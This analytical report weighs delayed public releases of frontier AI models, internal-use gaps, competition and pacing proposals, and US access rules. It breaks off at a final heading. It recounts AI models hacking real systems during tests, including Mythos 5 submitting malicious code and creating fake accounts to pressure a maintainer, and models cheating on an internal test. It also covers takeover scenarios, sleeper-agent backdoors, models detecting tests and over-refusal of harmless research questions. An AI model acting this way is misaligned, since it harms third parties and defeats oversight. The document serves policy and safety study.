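Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider API access followed, and the weights came last. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia later co-wrote its framework with Z.ai, so its praise is not fully independent. The delay gave the partners some time to prepare, but it did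 not make the safeguards durable, as the tests by Fasano and colleagues showed after the weights were published.

Someone also has to decide which tier a model belongs in. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, the developer largely makes that decision. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds and tests, because one company may withhold a model while another publishes a similar one. They point out that Anthropic had warned Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. By July 2025, DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the danger Anthropic had warned about, so without a common test, nobody could tell whether the two models were equally risky.

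## Does delaying public release lower or raise long-run risk?

Delaying a public release probably lowers the risk of misuse over the following weeks or months. The effect over several years is much less certain, because a developer that keeps a model from the public usually goes on using it internally. If its staff use the model to build a better one, the public falls further behind. A model with dangerous tendencies can also act on them inside the company or pass them on to its successor. The dispute is about whether these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of the extra time.

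### What a delay buys

A developer that delays public release can use the time to test the model and build safeguards, while defenders repair their software. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, call this period an "adaptation buffer". They suggest that security firms could use the newest models to patch flaws before attackers could use public models to exploit them. Anthropic tried roughly this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

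Delaying public release also keeps rival developers from using the model for their own AI research or distilling it, which would speed up the whole field and shrink the leading developer's advantage. That advantage matters for safety because a developer that is far ahead can more easily slow down when something looks wrong. The benefit of delay lasts only until rivals have an equally good model.

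### The argument against delaying only the public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that AI Futures Notes published in July 2026, argues that well-meant delays may do more harm than good. It is mainly concerned with takeovers, in which an AI system seizes control for goals that no human has, or on behalf of one person or a small group. It describes how this could happen in two repeating steps:

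1. A developer deploys a model internally, and the model does much of the research needed to build a more capable successor.
2. The developer releases the successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the developer uses it internally to build the next model.

The essay argues that intervening at public release is too late, because by then the earlier model has already determined its successor's goals. It illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which catastrophe follows a public release. In the forecast, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have prevented it.

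According to the essay, a developer could in theory keep such a model from the public until it is safe, since a model probably needs to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a public release. But a model that capable might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it, or escape from the company's computers. Thieves could also take the weights and release them. Even if none of this happened, competitors and governments would be under pressure to use something so valuable.

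The conclusion that delay is harmful needs several premises:

- A model that automates AI research largely determines its successor's goals.
- Nobody is likely to keep a model capable of takeover from the public for long.
- Delaying the public release does not slow development or internal use.
- A large internal-public gap does serious harm. Society has less time to understand new capabilities, power becomes more concentrated, and fewer people can use the best AI for safety research or for better public decisions.
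- A limited release to selected partners misses most of these benefits.

The claims about successors and about containing a dangerous model show at most that delaying release does not help prevent takeover. A delay could still be worthwhile if it reduced misuse. The argument that delay is harmful therefore depends on the gap between the models a company has internally and those available to the public, and on whether people outside the company could get the same benefits without a public release.

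The essay makes an exception for delays that also slow development and internal deployment. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it favors releasing the model publicly before the developer uses it for its own AI research, which reverses the usual order. Developers might object that internal use helps them find out whether a model is aligned. The essay concedes that this objection has some merit but favors starting with lower-stakes work. It adds that a model too dangerous to use anywhere may be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

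### Misuse over different horizons

The author of the essay calls the recommendation tentative and sets out several points against it. The most obvious is that a public release also reaches people who want to do harm. The essay's verdict on this depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Effect of delay on misuse | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks to months | Good | Fewer people can use the first models that could help cause a catastrophe |
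| About one to five years | Unclear | Attackers lack the model, but so do most defenders, and people learn less about how it behaves in real use |
| Longer | Probably bad, though not conclusively | Future AI may invent the worst weapons, so society's general ability to handle AI matters more than any specific defence |

The long-term conclusion is the least certain, because it assumes that the greatest dangers will come from technologies nobody has invented yet. If the main danger is a known pathogen, specific defences such as vaccines matter more, and a delay that gives people time to prepare them could have lasting value. The essay distinguishes biology from hacking. Defence is probably harder in biology, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering many defenders. That favours a public release with strong safeguards over a long delay, provided the developer keeps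 the weights private.

The essay also considers permanently keeping public models well behind internal ones, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. This might be the best protection against misuse for several years. But it would cost developers much of their revenue, and it would fail badly if any developer abandoned the policy, because society would suddenly have access to much more capable models without any experience of the intermediate ones.

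The essay judged the risk of a global catastrophe from Mythos Preview to be low and tentatively concluded that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training. The evidence on Project Glasswing can't show whether this is right, because nobody knows how many attacks an immediate release would have caused. The essay's argument is also about catastrophes, so it could be right even if an early release would have led to many costly but ordinary break-ins.

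Another of its counter-arguments is that delaying release may be a first step towards slowing development. One reader of a related proposal on researcher access likewise welcomed restrictions on public access as progress towards an eventual pause. In September 2026, OpenAI paused some training and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the delayed release did not cause the pause. The author asks people who support delay for this reason to say so openly.

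### How much research internal models already do

The claim that a model shapes its successor matters more as models do more of the research. In November 2026, METR estimated how far this had gone at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

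The estimate is rough. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. AI may also improve faster at tasks with clear answers than at the messier work of choosing what to research.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked out what a doubling would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI capabilities grow through both more computing power and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of earlier progress, and computing power kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If computing power had contributed only a third, the factor would be 2.5. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

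Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so algorithmic progress speeds up by less than their work does. In a simple model where work and experiments matter equally, a two- to threefold improvement in algorithms requires researchers to work about four to nine times faster. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a speed-up in their work of roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

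Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met when the company observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already met the threshold by 15 July, although METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on observations of current models.

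These findings make it harder to assume that internal deployment before release is harmless, but they do not show that Anthropic's models determine their successors' goals. A model can write code for experiments very quickly while people still choose what to train the next model to do and check the results. The essay's argument concerns full automation of AI research, which has not happened. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude comes close to full automation by the end of 2027.

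Earlier experiments show that a flaw could pass unnoticed from one model to another. Delaney and Acharya describe a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. In 2024, other researchers built "sleeper agents", models that passed every safety test and misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared. An AI system that produces training data for its successor could plant a flaw in a similar way. Both studies show that hidden flaws can survive testing, but they give little evidence of how likely a model is to create one by itself, because people planted the flaws on purpose.

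METR's estimate also strengthens an argument for delay. If access to the best models greatly speeds up research at Anthropic, public access should give rivals part of the same advantage. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest downside of a public release but guesses, without giving numbers, that the benefits are larger. The estimate suggests that both the internal danger and the help to rivals are greater, so it mainly supports slowing internal research and is much weaker evidence on whether to release sooner.

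### How a delay widens the gap

Suppose a developer's models improve at a steady pace *r*, and it releases each one *d* months after first using it internally. When the public receives a model, the developer's best internal model is ahead by about *r* × *d*. If the pace doubles, a three-month delay leaves the public as far behind as a six-month delay did before. If the developer stops developing and using its newest models during the delay, the delay adds nothing to the gap. This is why the essay's conclusion changes if the developer also slows its internal work.

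Rivals' releases can also limit the gap, since the public can use them. GPT-5.5, for instance, was only about four months behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's measure of exploit development, so once it was available, the public was no further behind than that, however long Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. A delay by one developer therefore widens the gap less than a rule that holds back every leading developer, and even such a rule may not bind foreign companies that publish weights. The argument against delay is strongest against coordinated delays that don't restrict internal use.

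A developer may also widen the gap for reasons unrelated to safety. Delaney and Acharya expected companies to keep models that were good at AI research for themselves, because selling access would help competitors catch up. But the need for revenue gives companies a reason to sell access. In June 2026, *Model access for third-parties*, a proposal discussed below, called it plausible that the current generation would be the last that anyone could buy. After a reader asked how companies would keep their revenue growing without selling better models, the author put the chance at about 10 per cent. OpenAI has since released two more generations of its Astra models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, so this has not happened yet.

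Some direct evidence suggests that the gap hides important changes from the public. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos Preview. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Someone who followed every public release could therefore have missed the development that METR considered most important.

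Outsiders still learned about the acceleration from METR's report, even though they didn't have the models. Anthropic had also announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April while withholding the model. Publishing information about a model can therefore give part of the warning that a public release would, while helping attackers less.

Public disclosure works badly if the company decides what to publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". The company's public risk report in August had said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall speed-up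 exceeded 2. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. Readers of the public report could not know how close the company was to a factor of 2.

### Dangers before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that developers and outside testers paid too much attention to public release. It compares the usual approach to safety tests for cars and toys, which make sense because those products mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still in the laboratory, so METR thinks research on dangerous pathogens is a better comparison.

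Thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. A test just before release comes too late to prevent these harms if the developer has already been using the model for months. Thieves could steal the model even if the developer stops using it, because the weights still exist.

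Delay can make theft more attractive. Delaney and Acharya note that a foreign rival that wants to reach the frontier has to steal an internal model, because stealing one that has been public for months would leave it behind. The longer a developer withholds its best model, the longer a thief can gain something that only the developer has. In 2025, Google described the security of Gemini 2.5 as aligned with the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Only the fifth level is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. Companies may have improved their security since then.

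METR agrees with the essay that internal models are a concern, but does not conclude that developers should release sooner. It thinks testing before release is probably necessary, but wants developers to test earlier too, at least before widespread internal use. It also recommends forecasting a model's capabilities before training it, better security and monitoring, more disclosure about unreleased models, and protection for whistleblowers. These measures weaken the argument against delay, because a developer could adopt all of them to address the internal danger while still delaying public release.

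Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, the UK's AISI asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI traced 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

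In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and some of those agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

The test conditions made unsanctioned actions more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, nobody monitored the runs live, and the task was close to impossible. Still, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions by Mythos 5 in nine of 43 runs, which is too many to dismiss as a fluke.

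In simulated repeats of the test, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked even though, when the researchers asked it directly about the same situations, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

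Other tests have gone wrong too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The company missed one case when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts. It then searched 481 million and found nothing else as severe. According to Fortune (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on an internal test. One was public, and the other was more powerful and unreleased.

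A developer that delays a release to test more adds some risk, especially if the testers remove safeguards to find out what the model can do. That risk is a reason to test more carefully but a poor reason to skip the tests, since the same model would be at least as dangerous if an attacker removed its safeguards. AISI now recommends that testers justify any internet access, watch runs live and expect capable models to exceed their instructions.

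The AISI incident also provides little evidence about how much a delay helps. By July, Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to partners and released the same model with safeguards as Claude Fable 5, yet the extent of the behaviour surprised AISI's testers. An outside test therefore revealed something important after the main release decisions. The incident supports METR's view that models can act harmfully outside ordinary public use. But it is only indirect evidence for the takeover argument, because the agents were trying to complete a hacking task that AISI had set them, not to shape a successor.

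### Equal access for outside researchers

If the gap between internal and public models is harmful mainly because outside safety researchers lack the best tools, a developer could give those researchers access without a public release. *Model access for third-parties* proposes "model access parity", under which selected outsiders could use the same models as a developer's staff. These outsiders could include independent evaluators, academic laboratories, people working on defences, and groups that develop safety techniques for the companies to adopt. The author thinks this might be worth more than increasing the staff of such organisations tenfold.

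This is because a fixed lag does more harm as AI speeds up research. The proposal gives three to six months as the expected lag of public models behind internal ones, and uses forecasts from the AI Futures model of AI progress to illustrate the effect. The figures show how many times faster software research would be with AI than without it.

| Forecast date | With the best internal model | With a model three months older | With a model six months older |
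|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

With a three-month lag, insiders would have an advantage of about 1.4 times in June 2028 and about 20 times in May 2029. The later figures are speculative, and the author expects them to exaggerate the gap for outside researchers, whose work often benefits less from AI than software research does. The dates may also be too late, because if Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress measures roughly the same thing, Anthropic had reached the June 2028 level by October 2026.

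The proposal ranks non-release as the most serious obstacle, followed by late release, safeguards, cost, and a lack of ways to adapt a model to a particular task. Several researchers who replied thought safeguards should rank higher. One said that filters against hacking had been a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems, and others said Claude Fable 5 had blocked harmless questions about papers or work on small experimental models. But another had used Fable for about two million tokens of research on the inner workings of models without trouble. These reports are anecdotal and mostly date from the model's first weeks.

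The case for public release involves a conflict between limiting help to rivals and supporting safety research. Anthropic has begun to block requests for help with frontier AI research, which reduces the advantage that rivals gain from a public model. But safety research often uses the same techniques, so a strict filter also removes one of the main benefits of releasing the model. Developers could exempt researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked. One respondent to this proposal noted that such programmes existed for security work but knew of none for AI research.

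Outsiders who use a model as a research assistant need enough computing power and few unnecessary refusals. Those who study the model itself may also need to fine-tune it or examine its internal activity. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without safeguards to evaluate, but permission to evaluate a model does not necessarily include permission to use it for other research. Even with the same model, outsiders could rarely run as many copies as a large company can. The proposal's author hopes that philanthropists would pay for the computing if developers charged no markup.

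*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively suggests that giving only selected groups access misses most of the benefits of a public release, which include showing what models can do and making society more aware of them. This is probably right about public awareness, and about concentration of power, since the developer would still choose who received the model. It is less convincing about technical safety research, because a few dozen well-equipped groups could do much of it. If a developer delays a release for several months while its own staff use the model for AI research, it could therefore prevent a substantial part of the harm from the delay by giving those groups access from the start.

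## How does competition affect the timing of releases?

Competition pushes developers to release models sooner than they would if they could all agree to wait. A company that spends another two months on safeguards may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, even if both would prefer a slower schedule. The evidence for this effect is fairly good, though nobody has measured how many weeks earlier models are released because of it. People often conflate it with another claim, that each release makes rivals work faster. That is plausible, but the effect of releases is much harder to separate from everything else that speeds up AI.

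### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms have each built a model that they think needs three more months of safety work. Each can release now or wait. The table shows the value of each outcome to firm A and then to firm B, based on profit and how much the firm cares about avoiding harm.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A releases now | 12, 4 | 7, 7 |

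Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose whether to release a model now or wait. If B waits, A gets 12 by releasing and 10 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 7 by releasing and 4 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both release and get 7 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait doesn't solve it, because either firm can gain 2 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

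Now suppose a regulator charges 4 for an early release. If B waits, A gets 8 by releasing and 10 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 4 by waiting. Both firms now wait, and neither pays the charge. With a charge of 2.5, both would wait only if each trusted the other to wait, because a firm that expected its rival to release would get 4.5 by releasing and 4 by waiting.

### From cutting corners to choosing a date

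The best-known earlier theory is *Racing to the precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, each deciding how much safety to give up for speed. More teams, or more hostility between them, can make a disaster more likely. More information about the teams' progress can also raise the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to sacrifice safety. The race in the model ends when one team succeeds, whereas companies now release new AI systems every few months and have to choose a date for each.

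Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models how two firms choose when to release an AI system. Both start developing at the same time. Their systems improve the longer they work on them, but at a slowing rate, and better systems do less harm. The first firm to release gets more than half the market, and both firms prefer to earn money sooner.

A firm without a rival would delay release until further improvement was no longer worth the postponed income. With a rival, waiting is risky because the other firm could release just before it and take the larger market share. Each firm is therefore willing to release earlier, as early as the point where leading with a poor model is no more profitable than following later with a good one. Qi finds that this point comes before the socially optimal release time, which also accounts for harm to everyone else.

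In Qi's main numerical example, the first firm gets 70 per cent of the market. Time is in arbitrary units, and the quality figures follow from Qi's formula.

| Policy | When firms stop improving the model | Quality, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 32% |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% |
| Credible voluntary commitments | 2.40 | 91% |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 93% |
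| Mandatory delay of 0.19 | 0.19 | 17% |

The quality standard reaches the social optimum because it directly forbids firms from releasing a worse model. But a regulator must be able to define quality, and a standard that is too strict also does harm. The tax makes firms pay for the damage they cause but leaves them the advantage of releasing first. Voluntary commitments work only if others can see when a firm breaks its promise and can punish it. Qi also finds that more competitors mean earlier releases, so a market with few firms might be safer in this respect, although it would concentrate power.

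The assumption that better models do less harm is the weakest part of the theory. It is reasonable when "better" means more reliable or better safeguarded, but a model that gets better at hacking becomes more dangerous. Qi's results therefore apply to a developer that uses extra time to make a model safer, but may be wrong for one that uses it to make the model more capable.

### Does a mandatory delay lower quality?

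Qi argues that a mandatory delay before release lowers the quality of AI models. Under such a rule, a firm has to announce that its model is finished, freeze it for a review, and wait before releasing it. Qi argues that firms respond by announcing earlier by exactly the length of the delay, so their models come out on the same date as before but with less work put into them. According to Qi, this result depends on the freeze, and quality would rise if firms could keep improving their models during the wait.

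The equations support neither conclusion. With a freeze, the delay postpones the leader's and the follower's income equally, so it reduces both by the same proportion and doesn't change which role earns more. Firms still announce at 0.38, and the model is released at 0.57 with its quality unchanged. Qi's appendix derives this cancellation but still gives the earlier date. If the whole market for a perfect model is worth 1, a firm that announced at 0.19 would earn about 0.12. It would earn about 0.21 by letting its rival lead and following with a better model.

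Without a freeze, a firm can announce an unfinished model at 0.19, keep working on it and release it at 0.38 as before. The delay then changes nothing unless it is longer than 0.38, which forces firms to release a better model later. Qi's result combines the early announcement from this case with the frozen model from the other case.

A delay can therefore lower quality in this way only if the model is frozen, but a freeze alone isn't enough. The effect could still occur in a case that Qi's equations leave out. If a foreign rival is exempt from the rule and about to launch, a firm that wants to match the rival's launch date has to freeze its own model earlier. A freeze also stops developers from fixing flaws that the review uncovers, which is a good reason to allow safety repairs during the wait.

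### Does competition hasten release?

The response to ChatGPT is the clearest historical example. When OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, Google had had a conversational model, LaMDA, for more than a year but had let only a limited number of people try it. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March. Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine in the same period. Because Google already had much of the technology, its reasons for releasing a chatbot had probably changed more than its ability to do so. But ChatGPT had also revealed the demand for such a product, which might have persuaded even a company without rivals to release one.

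By December 2025, OpenAI was under pressure from Google instead. Qi recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and moved resources from planned products to the next release. Qi also mentions unnamed industry sources who said that employees had asked for delays and been overruled. If the sources are right, this is the most direct evidence that competition speeds up releases, because employees thought this one was premature.

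Release dates alone are less informative. In Qi's own example, once one firm has released at time 0.38, the other earns more by waiting until 2.40 than by releasing immediately, yet Qi treats the release of four frontier models within about two weeks in November 2025 as confirmation of the theory. Qi also notes that 29 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but only four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The shorter gap isn't clear evidence of a rush, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before ChatGPT existed.

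Google's schedule in autumn 2026 is similarly ambiguous. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis. The benchmarking firm ranked it third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Google had a reason to hurry. But companies also release more often when research speeds up, or when they sell one advance as several models. Google also limited Gemini 4 Carbon, another of the four, to selected users at first.

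Companies sometimes delay or give up releases despite competition. OpenAI acknowledged in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and it had already given up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said its pause in training and testing had also hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A shortage of computing power may have reduced the harm from waiting, because a company that can't serve more customers loses less by launching later. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

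### Does release hasten competition?

Rivals learn from a release what is possible and what customers will pay for. They can also copy the model's outputs and use it in their own research. ChatGPT is the best example, since it drew other companies and a great deal of investment into the field. But training was also getting cheaper, and several companies were already building similar models, so it is unclear how much later those models would have arrived without ChatGPT.

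Rivals have also caught up with models that weren't available to the public. Other groups rebuilt GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding it, and an open-weight model reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview about seven months after Anthropic announced it. These cases show that rivals can catch up without a release, but not whether a release would have helped them catch up sooner.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He tries to use competition to improve safety by asking new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also inducing others to race towards superintelligence,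 and that its safety practices are too weak to make up for this.

Their dispute is about being ahead, and rivals can learn who is ahead from an announcement or a leak. So some of the acceleration that people attribute to releases may come from information alone. Developers treat information as valuable to competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research.

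If competition hastens releases but releases don't hasten competition, a company that waits alone loses customers without slowing anyone else down. If releases do hasten competition, waiting also gives rivals less reason and fewer means to hurry. The case for waiting alone as a way to slow the field therefore depends on whether releases hasten competition, which is less certain than the reverse. Researchers could test this by comparing rivals' internal schedules before and after a major release, but companies keep those schedules secret.

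### Measuring capabilities to pace the frontier

A company risks less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordination would let developers take time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. An agreement to coordinate needs a measure that everyone can check.

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss fell to about 0.68 to 0.70.

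OpenAI may be close to a pretraining loss of 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the company's loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. An unreleased OpenAI model from November had a loss of 0.732, and at that pace it would take about two and a half months to get from there to 0.70.

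Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself. His main objection is that loss ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the OpenAI figures he used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

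| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also warns that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. A limit on pretraining alone might lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan treats this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to detect that it was being tested.

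He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. He also supports a cooling-off period of some days before a company uses a new frontier model for its own AI research. Unlike a delay in public release, this would slow internal use too.

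Kaplan's data also show that competition hasn't forced Anthropic to sell every model it has. An internal model from November scored 186.3, while Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think even a simple limit on pre-training loss would help if a reasonable third party enforced it. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly, and thieves could steal the unused methods. Delayed releases create a similar reserve of unused capability.

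Shared measurements would meet one of Qi's conditions for voluntary commitments, because companies could see whether rivals were keeping to the limit. They could also have the effect that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman feared, because each company would learn how close its rivals are. Pachocki accepts that publishing OpenAI's figures helps competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

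Neither proposal yet includes a penalty for breaking the limit. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, but it can reverse that decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader most. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says it wants governments to help by changing companies' incentives. A charge on early release would be one way to do that.

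## How did the US government come to influence who gets access?

At the start of 2026, the US government tested new AI models only by agreement with their developers. That had changed by the end of June. Officials used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited a launch to about 20 companies at the government's request. Congress had passed no law requiring approval for releases.

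### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models since 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the older agreements.

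By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were not publicly available. Developers often weaken or remove a model's safeguards before giving it to CAISI, so that testers can see what it would do for someone who bypassed them. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret information.

These agreements did not allow CAISI to stop a release. The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such testing lowers risk only if someone acts on the results. For instance, the developer could strengthen its safeguards, or the government could protect its own computers before the release.

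### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June that added a procedure for the models best at hacking. An earlier draft, which he did not sign, would have given the government 90 days to review a model, as the privacy association IAPP reported. The signed version allows up to 30. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with these steps:

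1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that makes and breaks codes, decides after consulting other officials.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
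3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the limited release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no interval between the limited and public releases, so a developer that follows every step could delay its public release by barely more than 30 days or by much longer, depending on how long the partners' stage lasts.

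The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its users, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The 30-day period starts from the planned release to partners, so the framework does not restrict what a developer does with the model internally. A developer can ask about a model still under development but does not have to.

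The order also rules out reading this section as authority for mandatory licensing. The law and policy site Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing system this way anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one. But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, so they keep their powers under other laws, including export law.

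The order also directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and help distribute patches. Agencies must also make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These measures address the shortage of people to check and repair flaws, which slowed Project Glasswing. They may improve security more than the 30-day review does, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

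### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

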